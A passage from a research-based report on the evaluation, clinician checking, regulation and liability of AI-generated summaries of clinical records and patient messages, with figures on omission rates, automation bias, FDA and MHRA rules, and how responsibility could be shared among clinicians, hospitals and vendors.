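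Physicians put a lot into their summaries that isn't in earlier notes. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) extracted 33,522 facts from physician-written discharge summaries and found support in earlier documents for only 18.8%. The rest may include last-day decisions, conversations with the patient and follow-up plans. A physician's summary is therefore a poor standard for judging a model's, because a model that left out all of those facts would seem to have omitted most of the summary, even though it was never given the information.

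Blinding can fail as well. In the British study, reviewers guessed correctly 89.8% of the time whether a clinician or AI had written the summary, so their opinions about AI could have influenced their scores. They probably recognized the AI summaries by their padding. Reviewers agreed that a summary contained nothing superfluous in 91.9% of ratings for clinicians' summaries and 40.5% for AI ones. They noted 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. In one case, GPT-4 wrote that a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient's diabetes was getting worse. The doctor had in fact raised it because the patient tolerated the lower dose, and the blood test hadn't been done yet.

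AI summaries can be preferred and easy to edit but still inaccurate. In an earlier comparison of 100 hospital stays, physicians changed less of the text in AI summaries than in physician-written ones. But senior physicians who reviewed the results flagged more inaccuracies in the summaries that started as AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

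### How researchers score summaries

In many studies, clinicians rate summaries on a scale. The PDSQI-9, a scale designed for AI summaries of clinical notes, covers organisation, clarity, accuracy and usefulness. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) explains that it also addresses fabrications, omissions and stigmatising language, such as wording that makes a patient sound dishonest. A shared scale makes studies easier to compare, but raters have to know the record well to notice an omission and mark it down.

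Ratings also tend to cluster near the top of the scale. *DischargeBench* (2026), which tested chatbots that explain discharge instructions to simulated patients, found that physicians gave most conversations 4 or 5 out of 5. They agreed on overall quality but couldn't reliably say which conversations were better. The same may be true in Groningen, where the typical summary scored 14 out of 15 and reviewers' agreement was high. If nearly every summary gets top marks, reviewers can agree on almost all of them and still disagree about the few that need attention.

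Harm ratings are meant to separate serious errors from trivial ones. In the study of 100 emergency visits, the average error scored 0.57 on a scale that went up to 7, and only three errors scored 4 or more, the level for potentially permanent harm. The average is low because most errors were trivial, so those three errors are more informative for a hospital. Harm ratings also vary between raters, as they did in Stanford's discharge summary pilot, because each rater has to imagine what another doctor would have done with the summary.

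Researchers increasingly use language models to judge summaries, because a model can check thousands at low cost. How closely these judges agree with clinicians depends on the question. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites one study in which a model judge agreed closely with people about clinical summaries, and another in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of 11 criteria. Combining several judges helped only a little. The paper recommends testing a judge against physicians on each criterion separately, since a judge that recognises missing facts may still be poor at recognising danger.

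Human judgements are an imperfect standard for such tests. Lin and colleagues had two clinicians and GPT-5 mini judge whether a physician's summary reflected each of 300 sentences from the notes. The clinicians gave the same answer for 81% of sentences, and the model agreed with each of them on about 70%. The clinicians agreed with each other but not with the model on 58 sentences. A third reviewer, who didn't know the earlier answers, agreed with the model on 26 of these.

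Boll and colleagues tested whether summaries were still useful for a medical task, rather than relying on ratings. They trained models to predict heart failure from full admission notes or from summaries of different lengths, then measured how often a model gave a patient with heart failure a higher risk than a patient without it. This happened about 94% of the time with full notes, which averaged 412 words, and 90% with the shortest summaries, which averaged 87. The shortest summaries did worst in this test, even though a language model judge had rated them highest for factual accuracy. A very short summary has fewer places for errors, but it also has less room for the facts a doctor needs.

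This kind of test is objective, but it measures only the task the researchers chose. Many clues point towards heart failure, so a summary can lose several of them and still support the right prediction. But if a summary omits the invented patient's report of chest tightness, no other sentence can replace it.

### Why an average hides the dangerous cases

Suppose a clinic compares two tools on 10,000 patient messages, 100 of which mention an urgent symptom. Suppose also, for simplicity, that no summary has more than one omission.

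| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a harmless omission | 2,000 | 400 |
| Summaries that leave out an urgent symptom | 2 | 20 |
| Share of all summaries with an omission | 20.0% | 4.2% |
| Share of urgent symptoms left out | 2% | 20% |

Tool B makes about a fifth as many omissions as Tool A but misses ten times as many urgent symptoms, so a clinic that compared only average omissions would buy the more dangerous tool.

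A small random test probably wouldn't reveal the problem. A sample of 100 messages would contain only about one urgent symptom and would have an 82% chance of including none of Tool B's 20 serious omissions. The clinic would learn much more from 100 messages that all mention an urgent symptom. Tool B would miss the symptom in about 20 of them and Tool A in about two. A tool that missed none could still have a true miss rate of up to about 3%.

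The messages in such a test should resemble real ones, with the symptom near the end, described in everyday words and surrounded by other news. A tool that recognises "chest pain" in the first line may still miss "a tight feeling" in the third paragraph.

Rare errors add up when millions of people use a tool. Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026), which argues for independent evaluation of such tools, estimates that about half of nonfederal acute care hospitals in the US were using generative AI built into the EHR by the end of 2025. Clinicians use 16 million chart summaries in Epic each month. If one in 100,000 of those left out something dangerous and nobody noticed, 160 patients a month would be affected.

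Software that searches for omissions has the same weakness if its designers aim for a good average. Bedi and colleagues built a system that shows clinicians source sentences that a summary has probably missed. They set it to leave no more than 15% of important omissions unflagged, averaged over all documents. It could meet this target even if it flagged every omission for nine patients and none for the tenth. Bedi and colleagues say the guarantee doesn't apply to any single document or particular group of patients.

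### Whether some patients' summaries contain more errors

An average can also hide a group of patients for whom a tool works badly. Suppose that 900 of a clinic's 1,000 patients write fluent English, and the tool leaves an important fact out of 4% of their messages. The other 100 write in another language or in broken English, and it leaves one out of 20% of theirs. The overall rate is 5.6%, close to the rate for the majority.

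Researchers studying clinical summaries have seldom looked for such differences. Bednarczyk and colleagues reviewed 30 studies published up to June 2024. None reported assessing bias, only four described the patients' demographics, and 26 used English texts. The Groningen study had encouraging results for Dutch notes, but it doesn't show how well a tool in a Dutch hospital would summarise a message in Turkish or Arabic.

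The physician in Kahl and colleagues' study who noticed the missing premenstrual disorder wondered whether the model gave less weight to women's symptoms, but one case can't show a pattern. In Shemtob and colleagues' study, reviewers rarely saw bias in summaries by either AI or clinicians. But they judged one summary at a time, and this kind of bias may be visible only when someone compares many summaries of men's and women's records.

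The way researchers choose cases can also leave out the patients most at risk. Golchini and colleagues included only people with an earlier admission to the same hospital and complete documents from it. This made the comparison cleaner, but people who have recently moved or who seldom see a doctor have less complete records. At the eye clinic that tested AI summaries of questionnaires, some patients didn't fill in the form because of language difficulties, so the tool never summarised their answers.

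To test for unequal performance, a clinic could rewrite the invented patient's diary and message in fluent English, in short misspelt phrases, in Spanish and as her daughter would write them, keeping the facts the same. It could also change her age or sex. If the chest tightness appears first in the summary of the fluent version but is missing from the summary of the Spanish one, the difference comes from the tool, because her illness is the same in both. A single diary could mislead by chance, so the clinic would need to repeat the test with several dozen patients and generate more than one summary of each version.

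## How clinicians check summaries, and who is responsible

Most clinicians check AI summaries only partially, since a full check uses up the time the summary saves and a light one lets errors through. Hospitals, vendors and regulators rely on this partial check to catch errors before they affect patients.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Researchers call it over-reliance or automation bias when someone accepts an AI output without the check that would have caught its error. They usually measure it by giving clinicians material with known mistakes and counting how many the clinicians miss.

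Only some of these experiments used summaries or drafted replies. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites two that did, and *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (Targeted Oncology, 2026) reports a third. The others involved reading images or answering medical questions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one with mammograms, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested experts' estimates from tissue samples, and *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested answers to dermatology questions.

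| What clinicians checked | Summary or drafted reply? | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted replies to patients | Drafted reply | Physicians caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors | Fox and colleagues |
| Summaries with the source alongside | Summary | Clinicians found 50.4% of omissions | Fox and colleagues |
| Simulated discharge summaries in cancer care | Summary | Specialists found 47.8% of planted errors | Targeted Oncology |
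| Mammograms with a suggested category | Neither | When the suggestion was wrong, 19.8% to 45.5% of readings were correct, depending on experience | *Augmentation or erosion?* |
| Dermatology questions with an AI answer | Neither | Physicians who were right kept their answer in 64.6% of cases where the AI was wrong | Chanda and colleagues |
| Tissue samples with an AI estimate | Neither | Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments | *Stuck on Suggestions* |

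The result for drafted replies is the closest to everyday inbox work. If a clinic sent 1,000 replies that began as AI drafts, and 50 of the drafts contained an error like the ones in the test, physicians who caught a third of the errors would still send about 33 replies with errors to patients.

In the mammogram experiment, 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists read 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Experience evidently reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but didn't eliminate it. Few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time, so the exact figures don't carry over to practice.

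The 7% in the tissue study looks low mainly because it is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI and the expert agreed. Experts changed their judgment to agree with the AI in only 67 assessments, and in 38 of these they had initially been right. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more common, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. The sample was too small for the planned statistical tests. If the pattern holds, a physician who skims a summary between visits may be misled no more often than usual but make larger mistakes.

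Explaining an AI's advice doesn't necessarily help clinicians catch its errors. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised experiment with written cases in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when they came with visual explanations.

In the Chinese trial of a chatbot that took patients' histories, Tao and colleagues tested whether software could tell the notes of doctors who had read the chatbot's report from the notes of doctors who hadn't. The software did little better than chance, which is some evidence that doctors in real clinics don't simply copy what AI gives them. But nobody planted errors in the reports, so the trial can't show how many a doctor would have noticed.

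### Why omissions are harder to notice

When a summary omits a fact, the reader has no statement to question. Lin and colleagues explain that to find an omission, she has to go through the record, decide which facts matter, and check whether the summary includes them. This is nearly the same work as writing the summary.

The physicians who checked drafted replies caught omissions about as often as factual errors, which seems to contradict this. But a physician answering a patient normally has the patient's message and knows what a good answer should cover. A doctor who sees only a summary of a diary has neither advantage. Catching a plausible fabrication can also require checking the source. Shemtob and colleagues report that in the British study of invented records, the reviewer who noticed a made-up reason for a higher diabetes dose found it by returning to the full record.

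AI checkers have an even stronger bias towards noticing errors in the text over missing facts. Fox and colleagues took clinical notes that matched their transcripts and made a second version of each with one error. They then asked eight versions of an AI checker to rate both. On a measure where 50% is chance, the checkers scored 79% to 94% when someone had added or altered text, and 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. This may explain why one model in the cancer study could find 97.8% of planted errors, since the examples reported there, such as a wrong chemotherapy regimen, are visible in the text.

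The checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods flagged 36.9% of the notes that had an omission and 6.2% of the complete notes. Neither method worked when the missing fact was still mentioned in passing elsewhere in the note. Fox and colleagues work for a company that evaluates AI products, so they have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary checkers are inadequate.

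Lin and colleagues' omission detector did better than a system that asked a language model to judge the importance of every sentence. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of its suggested omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for the other system. But each system suggested up to ten sentences per patient, so using either would give the clinician more to read.

She can also decide where to look. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that scribes most often left out patients' social circumstances and worries, normal findings, and symptoms that patients reported, and it suggests checking these first. For patient-reported data, how she checks also depends on the length of the source. Most adults can read the invented patient's 300-word message in under two minutes, so her doctor can read all of it and use the summary only to get organised. But for a year of readings from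 four devices, the doctor has to rely on tested calculations.

### Links from a statement to its source

The main study of source references in chart summaries is *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*. Its software used a template, designed with specialist knowledge, to extract facts about heart failure from earlier notes, then wrote a summary with references at the end. Eight physicians each answered 19 questions about eight patients, alternating between the EHR alone and the EHR with a summary.

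Having a summary saved the clinicians little time, if any, but they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. Their answers were correct 88.0% of the time when they used the summary and 86.4% when they used only the EHR, so light checking did no measurable harm here.

The physicians relied on the summary for 82.7% of questions about past heart procedures, but for only 27.6% of questions about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, the group of drugs that includes ramipril. They may have thought a wrong answer about the drugs was riskier, or the summaries may not have contained the answer.

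These results depend on the summaries being good. The researchers didn't plant any errors in them, so they couldn't tell whether the references helped anyone catch one. Physicians liked having the references but had to scroll to the bottom of the page to see them. One suggestion was to show the source when the cursor rests on a statement.

After NYU Langone Health compared AI and physician-written summaries, it linked every fact in its AI summaries to the original note, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The links help clinicians check for fabrications, but not whether a summary is complete. The health system had also spent weeks defining a good account of a hospital stay, because its team found no agreed definition in the literature. Its "4Cs" standard requires an account to be complete, concise, cohesive and confabulation-free (free of fabrications).

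Chanda and colleagues' experiment shows how links can mislead. In it, 46 physicians answered a question, saw the AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

The danger was in cases where the physician was right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 of these cases when no source seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The numbers are small, and the experiment didn't assign convincing sources at random, so physicians who already doubted themselves may have been more likely to see support. The experiment also tested answers to questions, and a source may be easier to judge when it is a sentence in the patient's own diary. A hospital could measure how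 well its clinicians judge such sources by attaching irrelevant links to some statements in a test copy of its EHR and counting how many clinicians notice.

### Missing data, urgent messages and named reviewers

A summary can note what information is missing, for example four of 28 readings. *Artificial Intelligence*, a case report from surgical care, describes a clinical team that asked ChatGPT about a patient on a blood thinner but didn't mention that the dose was the low one used for prevention. The model cited studies of patients on full treatment doses, and the team concluded that it could continue as before. A second team spotted the mistake. If the answer had begun with "dose not given", the first team might have spotted it too.

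None of the studies described here tested whether such statements change what clinicians do. The heart failure study comes closest, because its summaries were meant to point out conflicts between notes. Physicians rated 62.1% of the summaries as effective at this, but rated their organisation and usefulness more favourably.

The review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends a clear escalation route for urgent patient messages and clinician review of every draft. It doesn't endorse letting software sort messages by urgency on its own. This is expert advice, and no trial supports it yet.

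A clinic can screen each original message before the AI summarises it, and send anything worrying to a nurse on duty. Suppose the clinic gets 100 messages a day, one of them urgent. If the screen caught the urgent message and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the nurse would have about six messages a day to open. That is little extra work if it lets the nurse see the urgent one sooner, provided that someone still reads the other 94.

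Naming a reviewer prevents the nurse and the doctor from each assuming the other has read the diary. In Stanford's discharge summary pilot, the reviewer was the discharging physician, who decided whether to use the draft. According to TechTarget, the one report of likely moderate harm went immediately to two independent investigators. No experiment has compared summaries with and without a named reviewer.

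### Monitoring after launch

Testing before launch can't cover every kind of patient, and vendors change their models and prompts. Many hospitals ask users to report errors, but users do this less once the tool is no longer new, so a fall in complaints may not mean that the tool has improved. At a Belgian university hospital, Yuksel (2025) gave a chart assistant to 28 physicians for a month, and 64% of them used it daily. After the hospital opened it to everyone, more than half of the clinicians used it at least weekly, but users sent less feedback than the pilot group had. Yuksel concludes that hospitals also need automated monitoring.

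A hospital that counts only physicians' ratings can also miss problems with the summaries. In San Diego's test of Epic's summaries, Kahl and colleagues found that physicians sometimes rated a summary positively and then described a problem with it in the comment box.

In random sampling, a reviewer checks a set number of summaries against their sources each month, so finding errors doesn't depend on anyone complaining. Finding rare errors takes a large sample. If 1% of summaries contain a serious omission, a sample needs about 300 summaries to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If reviewers notice only half of the omissions, they need to read about 600 to have the same chance of finding one, which takes 50 hours at five minutes each. A hospital can find more omissions in the same time by sampling more heavily from riskier groups, such as messages that mention a new symptom or come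 from patients writing in a second language.

An AI checker can pick out summaries for people to read, but the hospital has to adjust it to its own notes. Fox and colleagues tried their best method on notes from three commercial scribes. It flagged 85.1% of notes with a confirmed omission, but also 44.2% of notes in which earlier checks had found nothing wrong. The latter rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three products. Some of the flags on notes that had passed earlier checks may have been correct, because real notes tend to leave out more than the test notes did.

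### When a summariser counts as a medical device

Regulators mostly look at what the maker says a product is for. In the United States, Congress has exempted some software that supports clinical decisions from the rules for medical devices. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), published by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on 6 January, gives the agency's current interpretation of the exemption. Software must meet four criteria to qualify. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out the first, Haynes Boone's *A new era for clinical decision support software* the second and third, and Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) the fourth. The right-hand column shows how they apply to summaries.

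| The software | A summariser |
|---|---|
| Does not process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from certain medical equipment | Passes if it reads notes and messages, but may fail if it interprets a heart rhythm trace or a stream of glucose readings |
| Displays, analyses or prints medical information | Passes |
| Supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Passes if it helps the clinician decide, but fails if it advises the patient |
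| Lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software | Has a better case with links to the source than without them |

The first criterion matters most for patient-reported data. CITI Program, a training organisation, describes it as a clear dividing line and says software that uses signals or patterns is more likely to count as a device. It also says decision support for patients and caregivers is generally a device. A clinic could therefore find that software summarising a patient's typed diary is exempt, while software summarising her glucose sensor data, or a chatbot that tells her what to do, is not.

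The new guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version. The FDA will ease enforcement for some software that gives a clinician a single recommendation, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency did not ask for public comment first and that the guidance does not specifically mention artificial intelligence. Developers of language model summaries therefore have to work out how general software rules apply to them.

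Britain's medicines and devices regulator (MHRA) issued guidance on AI scribes in July 2026. HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026) says that tools that only transcribe, summarise clinical conversations, draft letters or suggest codes "for a clinician to review" are not medical devices. Tools that support diagnosis, treatment or prevention are medical devices, as are tools that place orders without a clinician's review. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* says that a summariser that can also suggest diagnoses is a device even if its label says it is only for administration. The guidance concerns tools that process conversations, so it applies to summaries of diaries and home readings only by analogy.

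Most British devices of this kind fall into Class I, the lowest-risk class, where makers declare their own products compliant. According to MedDeviceGuide's *MHRA ambient voice technology (AVT) AI scribe medical device qualification guide*, software that allows direct diagnosis belongs in Class IIa, which requires approval by an outside body. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* identified 118 AI scribes on offer to British clinicians in November 2025, and the makers explicitly claimed Class I status for only nine.

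The European Union is stricter about software that informs decisions. Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation puts software in Class IIa or higher if it provides information that clinicians use to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Software that only stores or passes on records is not a device. Summarization software falls between the two, and its classification depends on what the maker says it is for. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules, so the same product could be Class IIa there and Class I in Great Britain. The university hospital in Groningen set up its drafting tool to give no medical advice because of the EU rules.

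These rules can discourage safety features. The label "needs prompt review" on the invented patient's chest tightness is the most valuable part of her summary, but it also makes the product look more like software that supports diagnosis. A cautious vendor might remove the label so that the rules don't apply to its product.

### What the NHS requires

Health services can set requirements for products that are not devices. In England, suppliers have to show that health software is safe under the DCB0129 standard, and NHS organisations have to complete their own safety assessment under DCB0160. According to Bird & Bird, these duties apply whether or not the product is a device. NHS England also tells organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer and assess the risks to patients' data in the third version of its guidance on AI scribes, according to MedDeviceGuide.

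NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, tells NHS organisations to look closely at what their chosen product can do and make sure it has the right certification. These checks need to continue after purchase, because an update that adds suggested diagnoses can turn a plain summariser into a medical device. England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, has opened an investigation into these tools, according to Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026).

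### Who answers for a missed symptom

Suppose the summary of the invented patient's two weeks leaves out her chest tightness. Her doctor reads the summary on Wednesday morning and treats the cough without opening the message, and a week later she has a heart attack.

Clinicians usually consider the doctor responsible. Kahl and colleagues write that a physician has to verify a summary and "would be liable for acting on erroneous information". KevinMD's *The hidden risks of AI documentation tools in clinical practice* (2026) argues that a physician who signs a chart takes responsibility for every AI-written word in it. Neither statement is a court ruling. Both concern text that the physician could read, so they apply better to a fabrication than to a symptom that never appeared on the physician's screen.

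A negligence claim would probably depend on what a reasonable doctor would have done. Relying on the summary looks careless if most doctors read short messages themselves. The clinic bears more responsibility if it introduced the tool so that doctors could stop reading messages, and it also decided that a message from Sunday night could wait until Wednesday. In both the United States and England, employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence, so the patient might well claim against the clinic in any case. A claim against the vendor would need evidence that the product was defective or that the vendor had overstated what the product could do. The contract between vendor and clinic might then decide which of them paid.

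The audit log would be important evidence because it records whether the doctor opened the message. It could also show that she had four minutes between visits.

### What patients must be told

Privacy was one of the main concerns of the professionals Pakianathan and colleagues interviewed. Under EU and UK data protection law, a hospital must tell patients why it uses their data, on what legal basis, who receives it and how long the hospital keeps it. It usually doesn't need separate consent to use their records for their care. The Belgian hospital ran its model on its own servers, so it did not have to send patients' records to an outside AI company.

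HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, lets a clinic use records for treatment without asking the patient each time, and share them with a software company that signs a contract to protect them. The clinic has to give patients a general notice of how it uses their data, but HIPAA doesn't specifically require the notice to mention AI summaries. HIPAA also generally doesn't cover readings while they are only in a consumer app that the patient chose. A patient who shares two years of data from her watch may not realise that an AI model will process all of it, or that the clinic may keep it.

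Some states go further. In California, an AI-written message to a patient about clinical matters must include a notice that AI wrote it and instructions for reaching a person, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. A quick glance may technically satisfy that exception, but physicians in the planted-error study missed most of the errors in their drafts. In some states, everyone in the conversation must also agree before a visit is recorded for an AI scribe.

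### Should clinicians carry the responsibility alone?

The argument for leaving responsibility with the clinician is that she makes the decision and can examine the patient, ask another question or ignore the summary. In the blood thinner case, nobody had given the model the missing information, and only a clinician who knew the patient could have noticed the omission. The case report concludes that physicians must remain accountable. Patients can also easily identify a single responsible person, and that person has a strong reason to check the summary. If vendors paid for every error, some clinicians might check less.

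The argument for sharing liability starts from the evidence on checking. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* points out that training and design can reduce over-reliance but can't reliably remove it, and that heavy workloads and time pressure make it more likely. Clinicians seldom control their workload or schedule. The hospital sets the appointment times and decides which messages go to the summariser, while the vendor controls the model and often the prompt. Making the doctor solely liable gives her a reason to check but no time to do it, and gives the hospital and vendor less reason to fix the problem.

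The article proposes no-fault compensation, in which an injured patient receives money without proving who was to blame. This would suit errors caused jointly by a model's omission, a crowded schedule and a hurried reader. Its weakness is that hospitals or vendors with worse tools pay no more than others, unless the scheme charges them according to the harm those tools cause.

A hospital can share responsibility without waiting for a change in the law. Its contract could require the vendor to meet a tested limit on missed urgent symptoms and to pay for harm if a later version exceeds it. The hospital would answer for routing, staffing and monitoring, and the clinician for what she read and decided. This seems fairer than the common view that whoever signs is responsible for everything, because each party is responsible for the part it can change. The hospital would also have to decide how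 many minutes of checking it expects for each summary and schedule that time.
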